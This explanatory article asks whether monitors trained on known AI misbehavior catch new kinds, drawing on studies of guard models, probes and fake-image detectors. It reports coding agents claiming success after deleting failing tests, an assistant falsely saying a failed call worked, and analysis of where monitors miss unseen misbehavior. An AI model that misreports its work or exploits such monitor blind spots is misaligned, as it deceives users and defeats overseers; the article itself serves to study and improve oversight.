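# Can monitors trained on known AI misbehavior catch new kinds?

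## What is a monitor, and when is misbehavior new to it?

An AI monitor is an automatic system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal state and flags misbehavior. The models are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. "Misbehavior" is a loose term that covers acts as different as explaining how to break into a computer network, flattering a user who has lost touch with reality, and telling a programmer that the tests pass after deleting the one that failed. Developers build many monitors from examples of misbehavior they have already seen, but new kinds keep appearing, so it matters whether those monitors can catch them too.

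The obvious alternative is to train the model itself to behave. Developers do that too, and it only partly works. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to stop people from using Google's main model for cyberattacks, and they turned to monitoring because current training does not make models refuse such requests reliably enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into a subtler problem. It trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its own tests. Bad behavior on that test fell, but separate automated audits showed no improvement, so the training had mostly spoiled the test as a warning sign. (Other training did carry over to new situations, including training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of AIs behaving admirably.)

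Some misbehavior reaches real users. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of integration tests, but it had deleted a test it could not convert.

Developers treat monitoring as one defense among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it next to alignment training, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) and safeguards that block answers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company uses on its internal traffic: small classifiers on the model's internal state, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also uses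 monitoring as a measurement, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

### Four designs

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations labeled safe or unsafe. It reads the user's and the assistant's messages and outputs a probability that the conversation is unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a guard model on 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer with varying degrees of harmful intent, and labeled the conversations using another model's scores of how harmful the answers actually were.

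A prompted judge is a general language model that is given a transcript and instructions in ordinary words, then asked whether the transcript shows misbehavior. It needs no labeled examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a task together with the AI's solution or its full sequence of steps, and answers yes or no. In a second format, it must also quote the evidence if it finds misbehavior. Judges are flexible but expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that running a comparably capable model over every exchange could double the cost.

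Probes are far cheaper. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline recipe: take a labeled dataset and train a logistic regression on one layer's activations. The simplest probe in the Gemini work multiplies each token's activations x by learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

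score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Here σ is the logistic function. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% or so to a judge, a prompted Gemini model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

Another reason to read activations is Lindsey's (2026) worry, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that overseers will learn less from written output and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

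The remaining design, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, does not look for harm at all. It scores how unlike its training data an input is. Feng and colleagues fitted theirs to safe conversations only, using two main measures. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model trained on those conversations predicts the tokens of a new one. Mahalanobis distance treats the activations of the safe conversations as a cloud with center μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far outside the cloud a new point x lies:

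D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where safe conversations vary less. Such a measure can give a high score to a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language and a low score to a harmful one in familiar wording.

### From a score to an alarm

Guard models, probes and OOD detectors all output a score, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually score a large batch of harmless conversations of a kind the monitor already knows, then set the threshold so that only a small share, say 1%, score above it. That share is the false positive rate. They then score the bad conversations and apply the same threshold. The share above it is the recall, and the rest is the miss rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so at 1% about 22 of them set off the alarm.

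Suppose a monitor scores ten conversations. The five harmless ones get 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.22 and 0.91. In the one that gets 0.91, a nurse asks which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. The five bad ones get 0.48, 0.57, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.96.

| Threshold | Harmless conversations flagged | Bad conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 (recall 20%) |
| 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 (recall 40%) |
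| 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 (recall 100%) |

How many bad conversations the monitor catches depends almost entirely on whether the developer accepts a false alarm on the nurse. Avoiding that false alarm requires a threshold above 0.91, which misses four of the five bad conversations. If the developer accepts it, the threshold can drop to 0.30 and the monitor catches all five.

The same thing happened at full scale when Feng and colleagues asked a general instruction-following model to rate conversations from 0 to 100 for how well they kept to a set of principles. The model occasionally gave harmless conversations very low ratings. Holding false positives to 1% therefore required such a strict threshold that it caught only 50.1% of the unsafe conversations of a familiar type, compared with 90.8% for the guard model.

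Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The ten conversations above make 25 pairs of one bad and one harmless. The bad one scores higher in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.84. That is fairly high, even though the monitor has only 20% recall when no false alarms are allowed.

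The area covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a deployed monitor operates only at the low end. If harmless and bad scores formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.957 would correspond to recall of about 78% at a 5% false positive rate and only about 54% at 1%. Real monitors can do worse. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, reports one with the same AUROC whose recall was 64% on a 5% false positive budget and 74% on a 10% budget, with thresholds set to stay within each. It needed 80% on both. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. For several families of jailbreak, detection at the working threshold was well below what bell curves with the same AUROC would give.

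Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is a better measure than AUROC for judging monitors in use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic and even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) likewise favors recall at a 1% false positive rate where the stakes are high and monitoring is costly. AUROC is better suited to studying whether a model's internal states separate lies from truth at all, where setting a threshold would be unhelpful. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for that purpose, but acknowledges that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives.

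### Four degrees of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and results for one of them say little about the others.

The mildest form of novelty is a new example of a kind of misbehavior the monitor was trained on. The unsafe conversations in the guard model's training set are mostly objectionable answers to objectionable questions. A new example might be a user asking in which countries people are less intelligent, and an assistant answering with a ranking by IQ. The 90.8% recall above comes from 784 conversations like this one.

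A known kind of misbehavior can also appear in a new setting. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, but existing types of probe did poorly on very long prompts. Sometimes the new setting leads to more false alarms. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. They transferred reasonably well on Llama models, but on Qwen models, catching 90% of the lies meant flagging more than 30% of the truthful answers.

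Misbehavior can also be new to a monitor because a different model produces it, even when the type of misbehavior and the setting are familiar. *OwlSight* (2026) tests a monitor of written reasoning on two models whose reasoning it wasn't trained on, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The monitor scored 86 and 76 out of 100 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but only 38 and 15 for problems with following instructions. General-purpose models used as monitors also scored low on the instruction problems, below 36, so these problems are probably hard to spot whichever model produces them.

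The last kind is unseen misbehavior, a type with no examples in the training set. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can call outside software functions, such as one that adds "buy groceries" to a to-do list. In the guard model's training data, these calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". In the test, the call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked, a kind of lie that nothing in training marked as unsafe.

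These degrees have no sharp borders. For example, the benchmark that contains the grocery lie has a separate test set in which the assistant hides function calls it did make. Training a monitor on either set improves its detection of the other, so whether they are two kinds of misbehavior or one is partly subjective.

Whether misbehavior is new also depends on the monitor's training set. If the guard model's examples included some failed function calls, the grocery lie would be a known kind. Commercial guard models are hard to test for this reason, since they have trained on vast safety datasets and an outsider would struggle to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set. The choice of reference examples also affects detection in less predictable ways. In *Beyond AUROC*, detection of one jailbreak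 family on the Vicuna model rose from 1% to 100% when the malicious reference examples were put in that family's form, but on the Mistral model the same sort of change lowered detection from 44% to 34% or less.

A kind of misbehavior can be missing from a monitor's labeled examples but still be familiar from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including many examples of lying and flattery. Feng and colleagues accept that some of their unseen kinds are not new in this sense. They argue that a guard model learns what to flag from the labeled examples it sees after pretraining, so having read about lying does not necessarily help it much. The distinction between new and familiar kinds is even less clear for a prompted judge, because it has no labeled examples to compare against. It relies on pretraining, general training and the wording of its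 instructions.

Novelty is different from deliberate evasion, in which a user or the AI itself tries to get past the monitor. A monitor can miss a new kind of misbehavior even when nobody is trying to evade it.

We can test whether a monitor catches new kinds of misbehavior by withholding an entire kind from its training, setting its threshold on familiar safe conversations, and measuring how far recall falls between the kinds it trained on and the one it did not. In a test like this, Feng and colleagues found recall of 90.8% on known misbehavior and an average of 31.3% across seven unseen kinds, ranging from 0.0% to 82.7%. (The average they print, 38.8%, includes the known misbehavior as an eighth test set.) Recall on known and unseen kinds must be compared at the same threshold, because changing the threshold changes recall. Allowing 2% false positives raised the eight-set average from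 38.8% to 44.1%, and allowing 0.5% lowered it to 33.7%.

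## What happens when fake-media detectors meet a generator they have not seen?

Researchers who build fake-image detectors have run held-out-kind tests for years. In their field, the kinds are generators, the models that produce synthetic images, audio, video or text. Researchers can withhold dozens of image generators from training, and companies keep releasing new ones.

Detecting fake images is only loosely comparable to detecting AI misbehavior and is, if anything, easier. Fakes from two image generators are probably more alike than flattery and a false report about a software test are, and nobody has to argue about whether a given image came from a generator.

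### From GANs to diffusion models

In 2020 Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a single generator, ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which one neural network learns to make images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The classifier also recognized images from similar generators, which raised the hope that a detector would not need examples from every generator. Wang and colleagues included a caution in their paper's title, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, where CNN refers to the convolutional neural networks inside those generators. Park and Owens (2024) recount in *Community Forensics* that the result was very sensitive to how the researchers had altered the training images to add variety, and that later work found no transfer to newer generators.

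The newer generators were mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. They leave different traces than older generators do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* that the traces of ProGAN and Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model, lie in largely separate frequency bands of the image.

In 2023 Ojha and colleagues built a detector that was in effect a probe. They trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP, a large vision model that had learned from images and their captions, and left CLIP itself unchanged. As with the detector's predecessor, all the fakes in its training data came from ProGAN, but it did much better on diffusion models.

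Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, retested these and later detectors on six benchmarks. The first consists of GAN images and the second of diffusion-model images. The fifth, Chameleon, contains convincing fakes of unknown origin. The numbers are the percentage of images each detector classified correctly.

| Detector and source of its training fakes | ForenSynths | Universal-FakeDetect | GenImage | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics |
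|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 (ProGAN) | 75.3 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Ojha and colleagues, 2023 (ProGAN) | 89.4 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 54.0 |
| SAFE (ProGAN) | 96.2 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 44.7 | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| B-Free (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 81.1 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Park and Owens (about 4,800 generators) | 92.3 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 86.8 |

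SAFE is the most striking case. Its results on the first three benchmarks alone would suggest that the problem was solved, but on the other three it was close to guessing. About 57% of the Chameleon images are real, so a detector that labeled every image real would score nearly as well as SAFE's 59.2%.

High scores on GenImage may also be misleading. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), later analysis found that compression and resolution confound the benchmark's results, so a detector can score well by picking up on how the files were saved rather than whether they were generated.

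### Fakes from social media

Researchers generate most benchmark images themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead uses deepfakes (synthetic or manipulated media that pass for genuine recordings) that people shared on social media during 2024. The best off-the-shelf open-source detector for any medium had an AUROC of 0.58. On average, AUROC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets researchers had originally used to test these detectors. Even a perfect score would fall to 0.5 after a 50% drop, so the video detectors were, on average, no better than guessing.

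The drop combines the effects of new generators with those of other differences. Media from social networks have usually been compressed, cropped and re-uploaded, and they show different people and scenes from the academic datasets.

Poor tuning also accounts for some of the gap. In the original evaluation, three fine-tuned open-source models had accuracies between 61% and 69%, against 82% for the leading commercial detector. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose better training settings for one of the three, which follows the design of Ojha and colleagues, and its accuracy rose by 18 points to 81%. That almost matches the commercial detector, but both still misclassify nearly one item in five.

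Voice detectors did about as badly as the others, with a 48% drop. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) distinguishes two ways a voice detector's training set can be too narrow: too few generators, or too few sources of real recordings. Image studies often change the generators and the sources of real images at once. Park and Owens point out that detectors of machine-written text use methods that closely resemble those for images. But the image results can't show how well a text detector works on a new language model.

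### Tests with current generators

In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner test, using figures from scientific papers. They collected 72,965 real figures and used two current generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, to produce 150,807 synthetic ones based on the same papers. They converted every image to the same file format, matched the resolutions, and never let figures from one paper appear in both the training and test data. These controls left a detector with few cues other than how each generator draws.

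They then trained nine detectors on the real figures plus the fakes from one generator. At the default threshold of 0.5, a detector called Effort, trained on Nano Banana figures, flagged 97.57% of new Nano Banana figures but only 28.40% of the GPT figures. It wrongly flagged 0.28% of real figures, so a test on familiar data would have shown few missed fakes or false alarms. Training on GPT figures instead let it flag 98.99% of GPT figures and 51.95% of Nano Banana figures.

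The other detectors mostly followed the same pattern. Averaged over all nine, recall fell from 83.3% to 48.7% when the training fakes came from Nano Banana, and from 87.5% to 26.1% when they came from GPT. One apparent exception, a detector called NPR, was trained on Nano Banana fakes and caught 87.69% of the GPT figures, but it also flagged 34.2% of the real ones. A detector that flags figures so readily will catch some unfamiliar fakes, but its false alarms would make it useless to a journal editor.

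After training on examples from both generators, Effort caught 95.81% of the GPT figures and 92.63% of the Nano Banana figures, with 1.7% false positives. The version its developers released, which had not been trained on scientific figures, caught 0.95% of the fakes.

The widest recent comparison comes from Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, who tested twelve detectors on 33 generators. They used seven detectors as released. They trained the other five, including their own, FOX, on a single dataset in which 98.4% of the fakes came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the 33 generators contributed to that dataset. Six of the twelve had an AUROC above 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early diffusion model. All six did worse on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2:

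| Detector | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AUROC, GPT-Image-2 | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy, GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCraft | 0.96 | 0.59 | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| SPAI | 0.99 | 0.64 | 84.8% | 62.9% |
| B-Free | 1.00 | 0.73 | 98.9% | 72.1% |
| B-Free, retrained | 0.97 | 0.79 | 95.1% | 76.4% |
| DINO-MAC, retrained | 1.00 | 0.81 | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| FOX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 99.7% | 76.3% |

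B-Free's perfect score on Stable Diffusion is expected because its original training fakes came from a later version of the same generator. Two detectors outside the table, DeFake and SIDA, started lower, but their scores changed little between the two generators. DeFake went from 0.89 on Stable Diffusion to 0.83 on GPT-Image-2, and SIDA went from 0.81 to 0.82. On GPT-Image-2, both beat every detector in the table except FOX.

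The accuracies on GPT-Image-2 overstate how well the detectors spot its fakes. The test compared 474 GPT-Image-2 fakes with 1,000 real images from each of five sources. If accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, as the rest of the results imply, a detector that called everything real would score 68%. FOX and B-Free made very few errors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the real images were the same in both tests, so nearly all their errors on GPT-Image-2 must be missed fakes. FOX's accuracy of 76.3% then means it caught a little over a quarter of the fakes, and B-Free's 72.1% means it caught less than a fifth.

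FOX had low recall despite an AUROC of 0.91 because most of the fakes scored below its threshold. The same happened with Adobe's Firefly, where FOX had an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 58.7%. A lower threshold would catch many of these fakes, but a developer would need some examples from the new generator to know how far to lower it.

On other generators, some detectors could not even reliably rank fake images above real ones. FOX's AUROC on FLUX.2 Klein was 0.54. RINE, one of the detectors used as released, scored 0.12, so it usually rated the real image as more suspicious than the fake. DeFake, which does worse than FOX on average, scored 0.87.

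### Better vision models

Putting a small classifier on top of a large vision model still works well, provided that the vision model is kept up to date. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) attached one linear layer to DINOv3, a recent model that learned from images without captions, and trained only that layer, using fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. On four collections of images from social media and internet forums, the detector averaged 94.0% accuracy, compared with 63.6% when the same method used the previous model, DINOv2.

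The best of the specialized detectors they tested, DDA, averaged 85.0%. The rest averaged between 52% and 64%, mainly because they missed fakes. For instance, NPR correctly passed 99.9% of the real images in Chameleon but caught only 4.6% of the fake ones. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) agree that a linear classifier on DINOv3 can beat specialized detectors on such images, in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*.

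Zhou and colleagues think newer vision models help so much because they have seen more AI-generated images. Links to Civitai and Liblib, two large sites for sharing such images, became rapidly more common in web archives from 2023 onward, so a model trained on recent web data has probably seen many fakes, though without labels. Captions may also help, because they sometimes identify an image as AI-generated, as Cai and colleagues note. They use this by starting the classifier from text descriptions of real and AI-generated images.

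If that explanation is right, far fewer generators were new to these detectors than their training sets suggest. The labeled fakes came from one old generator, but the vision model's own training data already included images from many others. Detectors would also need a new vision model every so often, trained on web data that includes the latest fakes. The evidence is indirect, however. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the controlled experiment, which would require training a large vision model with and without synthetic images.

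*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) puts more weight on features that fakes share. Linear classifiers on several vision models learned from 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and transferred well to other diffusion models, with larger vision models doing much better. Leakage from the classifier's training set could not explain this, so the study concludes that diffusion models leave shared features in their images that a large vision model can detect. Both explanations could be true, because a vision model may have learned those shared features from seeing so many fakes.

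The choice of training fakes matters even with DINOv3. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 features, but they used their Gemini dataset, which consists largely of edited photographs. The classifier's AUROC on Chameleon was only 0.69. Zhou and colleagues had 91.4% accuracy on Chameleon with a similar classifier and fully synthetic training images. The two set-ups differ in other details too, but the gap is large enough that the vision model shouldn't be treated as sufficient on its own. Zhou and colleagues also found that their classifiers did poorly on images with small local edits and on images badly degraded in transmission.

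*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) argues that training a detector of this type on thousands of generated images is unnecessary and may make it rely on the quirks of particular generators.

### More generators in training

An obvious remedy is to train on more generators. *D³* (2024) describes an early experiment in which detectors were trained on one, two, four or eight generators, added in three different random orders, and tested on the same 12 unseen generators. Both the paper's new detector and the design of Ojha and colleagues improved steadily on the unseen generators with more training generators.

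Park and Owens took this much further. They downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and sampled about 400 images from each. Many of these generators were hobbyists' variants of Stable Diffusion. Adding other open-source and commercial generators brought the collection to 4,803 generators and 2.7 million images. They held out 21 generators for testing.

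The key experiment kept the total number of training images fixed and changed only how many generators they came from. Detection improved as the number of generators rose, which is the best evidence here that variety itself helps. The added generators were all latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image, but the largest gains were on types that work differently, such as GANs and diffusion models that operate directly on pixels. Adding generators with different designs still improved results significantly, because detectors did not fully transfer from one design to another.

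Qin and colleagues found that when they trained existing detectors on more and more generators, performance first rose and then fell. They attributed the decline to two problems. Fakes from many generators are so varied that they overlap more with real images, and a detector that relies on a frozen vision model can't adapt its features to separate the two.

Their retraining experiment supports the second point. They trained a range of detectors on images from the same several thousand generators and tested them on four of the benchmarks in the first table. Ojha and colleagues' frozen-CLIP design averaged 59.8%, compared with 77.3% when trained on ProGAN alone. Ordinary image-recognition networks did far better with the varied data, with one, Swin, averaging 89.7%. Qin and colleagues reached 95.5% with their own detector, which lets the vision model adapt slightly and describes each image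 as a mixture of a few dozen typical patterns.

This largely reconciles the two studies. Park and Owens trained their whole network rather than just a small classifier on top, so it could use the variety.

Studies of face deepfakes disagree in a similar way. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work that found detection improves predictably with the amount and diversity of fake data. That work used ScaleDF, a dataset with 8.8 million fakes from 102 methods. But when *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million ScaleDF samples to its original 2.3 million face images, its detector's AUROC on deepfakes fell by 4.9% in relative terms. The paper concludes that the balance and quality of the data matter more than the amount.

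*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* trains a detector without any deepfakes. The training set contained 25,000 real images and an equal number of artificial fakes, made from those same images by a generic blending procedure. The detector still averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on datasets of actual deepfakes, higher than leading methods trained on a standard deepfake dataset. This works because many face deepfakes involve pasting one image into another, whatever software made them. This approach would presumably help little with the newest image editors, which, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out, redraw the entire picture and leave no seam.

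### Searching for hard fakes

Another approach is to get more varied training images from the generators a developer already has. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Detectors Fail* that a generator can make many more kinds of image than it does with ordinary prompts and default settings. Their method, PROBE, uses the detector's mistakes to steer the generator toward realistic images that the detector classifies as real. The developer then adds these images to the training set, labeled "fake", and trains the detector further.

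They tested it on seven benchmarks using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes. A standard network, ResNet-50, improved from 63.5% to 78.1%, and a detector built on DINOv2 improved from 87.4% to 93.9%. Some of the gain came from having more fakes. On five of the benchmarks, extra images that Stable Diffusion generated normally raised ResNet-50 from 62.9% to 67.5%, while the hard images raised it to 76.0%. So the search accounts for roughly two thirds of that improvement.

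Most of the benefit came in the first round, and the next two added 1.3 and 0.7 points. Using hard images from three generators instead of one, with the same total number of images, raised the average from 78.1% to 80.2%. This fits Park and Owens's finding that variety helps.

The averages include some complete failures. ResNet-50 performed at chance on images from BigGAN, Firefly and DALL-E 2 before the extra training, and at chance or slightly below afterward. Hard examples from one generator apparently expose only some of a detector's weaknesses. The DINOv2 version did transfer to more distant designs, improving from 83.7% to 93.8% on six GANs and one generator of another type.

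### Generators newer than the detector

Testing a detector on an existing generator held out of its training only approximates testing it on a future one. Researchers choose their methods and settings with existing generators in mind, and the held-out generator may share its design or training data with those used to train the detector.

Even small changes to a generator can make detectors less accurate. Cao and colleagues tested several detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from a version fine-tuned to produce more photographic images, using identical prompts, random seeds and other settings. Most detectors did well on the original and substantially worse on the fine-tuned version, although neither version had been in their training data.

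The clearest evidence on later generators comes from the 33-generator comparison, because 14 of the 33 appeared after December 2024. The released version of B-Free was trained on images from a much older generator. Its AUROC averages 0.97 on the 19 earlier generators and 0.86 on the 14 later ones. FOX does better on the later ones, averaging 0.93, and averages 0.96 across all 33. The test is less strict for FOX, since its training data included some images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which is newer than some of the 14.

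Some of the gains from better vision models therefore persist. But using a recent vision model does not guarantee good detection. DINO-MAC, which also builds on DINOv3 and was trained on the same data as FOX, averaged only 0.86 on the newer generators, below the retrained B-Free at 0.89.

The best evidence for PROBE comes from the DINOv2 detector, which was trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The hard examples raised its balanced accuracy on two later generators, from 88.1% to 97.5% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 49.3% to 66.8% on FLUX. The gain on FLUX is large, but the detector is still wrong about a third of the time. Both generators existed well before Cao and colleagues built their detector, so this tests transfer to generators newer than the one used in training, not to ones that did not yet exist.

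There is clear evidence that training on thousands of generators helps detectors catch fakes from held-out generators, including commercial ones, but less evidence that it helps with later releases. Qin and colleagues, whose detector had the best average on the six benchmarks, acknowledge that they don't know how it would perform on generators built with fundamentally new techniques.

A generator's release date is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. Of the 14 newest generators, FOX recognized Wan 2.5, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Seedream 5.0 almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 or higher, but it was close to guessing on FLUX.2 Klein, a failure that tests on the other four would not have predicted.

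## Why does a detector miss a new kind after learning the old ones almost perfectly?

Effort, the detector that caught 98% of new figures from its training generator and 28% from another, easily learned its training set. Training adjusts a detector until its outputs match the labels, and the detector can use any feature that helps, even one unrelated to what makes the fakes fake.

### Surface cues

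A surface cue is a feature that accompanies the bad cases in training but isn't what makes them bad. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, planted one by training a classifier on 18,000 real images of cats and 18,000 ProGAN images of dogs, so the animal predicted the label perfectly. When they tested it on real dogs and generated cats, accuracy fell sharply because the classifier had relied heavily on telling cats from dogs.

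The paper's own method, which analyzes an image patch by patch, still performed well after training on the same confounded images. So a detector's design can also affect which feature it learns, even when the training data provides no way to distinguish two features.

Cues also arise by accident. *BIAS-ID* (2026) points out that the real and generated images in a training set can differ in compression and resizing, as they do in GenImage. A program that recognizes cows can ignore compression because the cow is still visible, but a fake-image detector has to pick up faint traces that people can't see, and compression leaves similar traces.

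In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define "shortcuts" as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They note related problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that all learning systems may be prone to shortcuts.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a monitor uses only two numbers from each conversation: m, which measures real misbehavior, and s, which measures a surface cue such as crude language. In training, every safe conversation has m = 0 and s = 0, and every unsafe one has m = 1 and s = 3. The value of s is larger because the cue is more conspicuous than the misbehavior.

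Many lines separate those two points. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, build on a known result about which one training picks. If a line can separate the examples, a linear classifier trained long enough in the usual way approaches the widest-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. This applies to probes that use logistic regression. With two points, the widest-margin boundary crosses the segment between them at its midpoint, (0.5, 1.5), at a right angle:

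m + 3s = 5

The monitor flags anything that scores above 5.

| Conversation | (m, s) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe | (0, 0) | 0 | Passes, correctly |
| Known unsafe | (1, 3) | 10 | Flagged, correctly |
| Unseen kind without the cue | (1, 0) | 1 | Passes, wrongly |
| Harmless lookalike | (0, 3) | 9 | Flagged, wrongly |

This monitor would score perfectly on a test of familiar kinds. The boundary m = 0.5 separates the training examples just as well, and it would get all four cases right. But it is only 0.5 from the nearest example, while the boundary that uses the cue is about 1.6 away.

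The monitor makes both mistakes when the cue is stronger than the real feature, and neither when it is weaker. If the unsafe cases sit at (1, c), the boundary becomes m + cs = (1 + c²)/2. The unseen kind still scores 1, which is above the threshold only if c is less than 1, and the lookalike scores c², which is above it only if c is greater than 1.

If we add unsafe cases without the cue, at (1, 0), to the training set, they become the unsafe cases closest to (0, 0), so the widest-margin boundary moves to m = 0.5 and the weight on s drops to zero. The monitor now also passes the lookalike, although it never trained on one.

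Adding harmless lookalikes at (0, 3) instead moves the boundary to the same place, so the monitor catches the unseen kind without any examples of it. This would help developers, who can collect harmless conversations with crude language far more easily than examples of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

### Too few counterexamples

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied a similar two-feature dataset that included examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label. The widest-margin boundary correctly ignored the cue, but actual training approached that boundary extremely slowly.

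At the start of training, every example affects the weights about equally, so a cue that is right in a share p of cases gains weight in proportion to its size times 2p − 1. A cue that is three times the size of the real feature and right 90% of the time gains weight 2.4 times as fast as the real feature. Later training reduces the cue's relative influence, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving that influence requires squaring the training time.

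The effect also appeared in neural networks. In the original set of images, an added cue was right half the time. Copying the images where it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one added no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

With realistic data, even the widest-margin boundary may use the cue. The boundary with the widest margin is the one with the smallest weights, and separating a large, varied set of examples by their real features takes large weights. Sorting most examples by the cue and using the real features only for the few counterexamples takes smaller weights.

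Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature always matched the label. Another, ten times larger, matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model was 100% accurate on the training set but less than 40% accurate on a test set where the larger feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The larger feature had also failed to match the label in roughly 100 training examples, but the model had fitted those using the noise features, in effect memorizing them.

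Changing the loss function can help. When Puli and colleagues used loss functions that favor similar margins on all examples, their models relied less on cues in several image and language tasks. But this wouldn't help the original two-feature monitor, because its training set has no counterexamples.

### The harmless class as the default

In the two-feature example, the score only adds up signs of known misbehavior. A conversation that lacks those signs passes, even though nothing in the score counts as evidence that it is safe.

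Fake-image detectors can miss a new kind of fake after learning the old kind almost perfectly. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) showed this in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* before proposing their CLIP-based alternative. They examined the 2020 design, a network trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 ProGAN fakes, and counted its errors on real and fake images separately.

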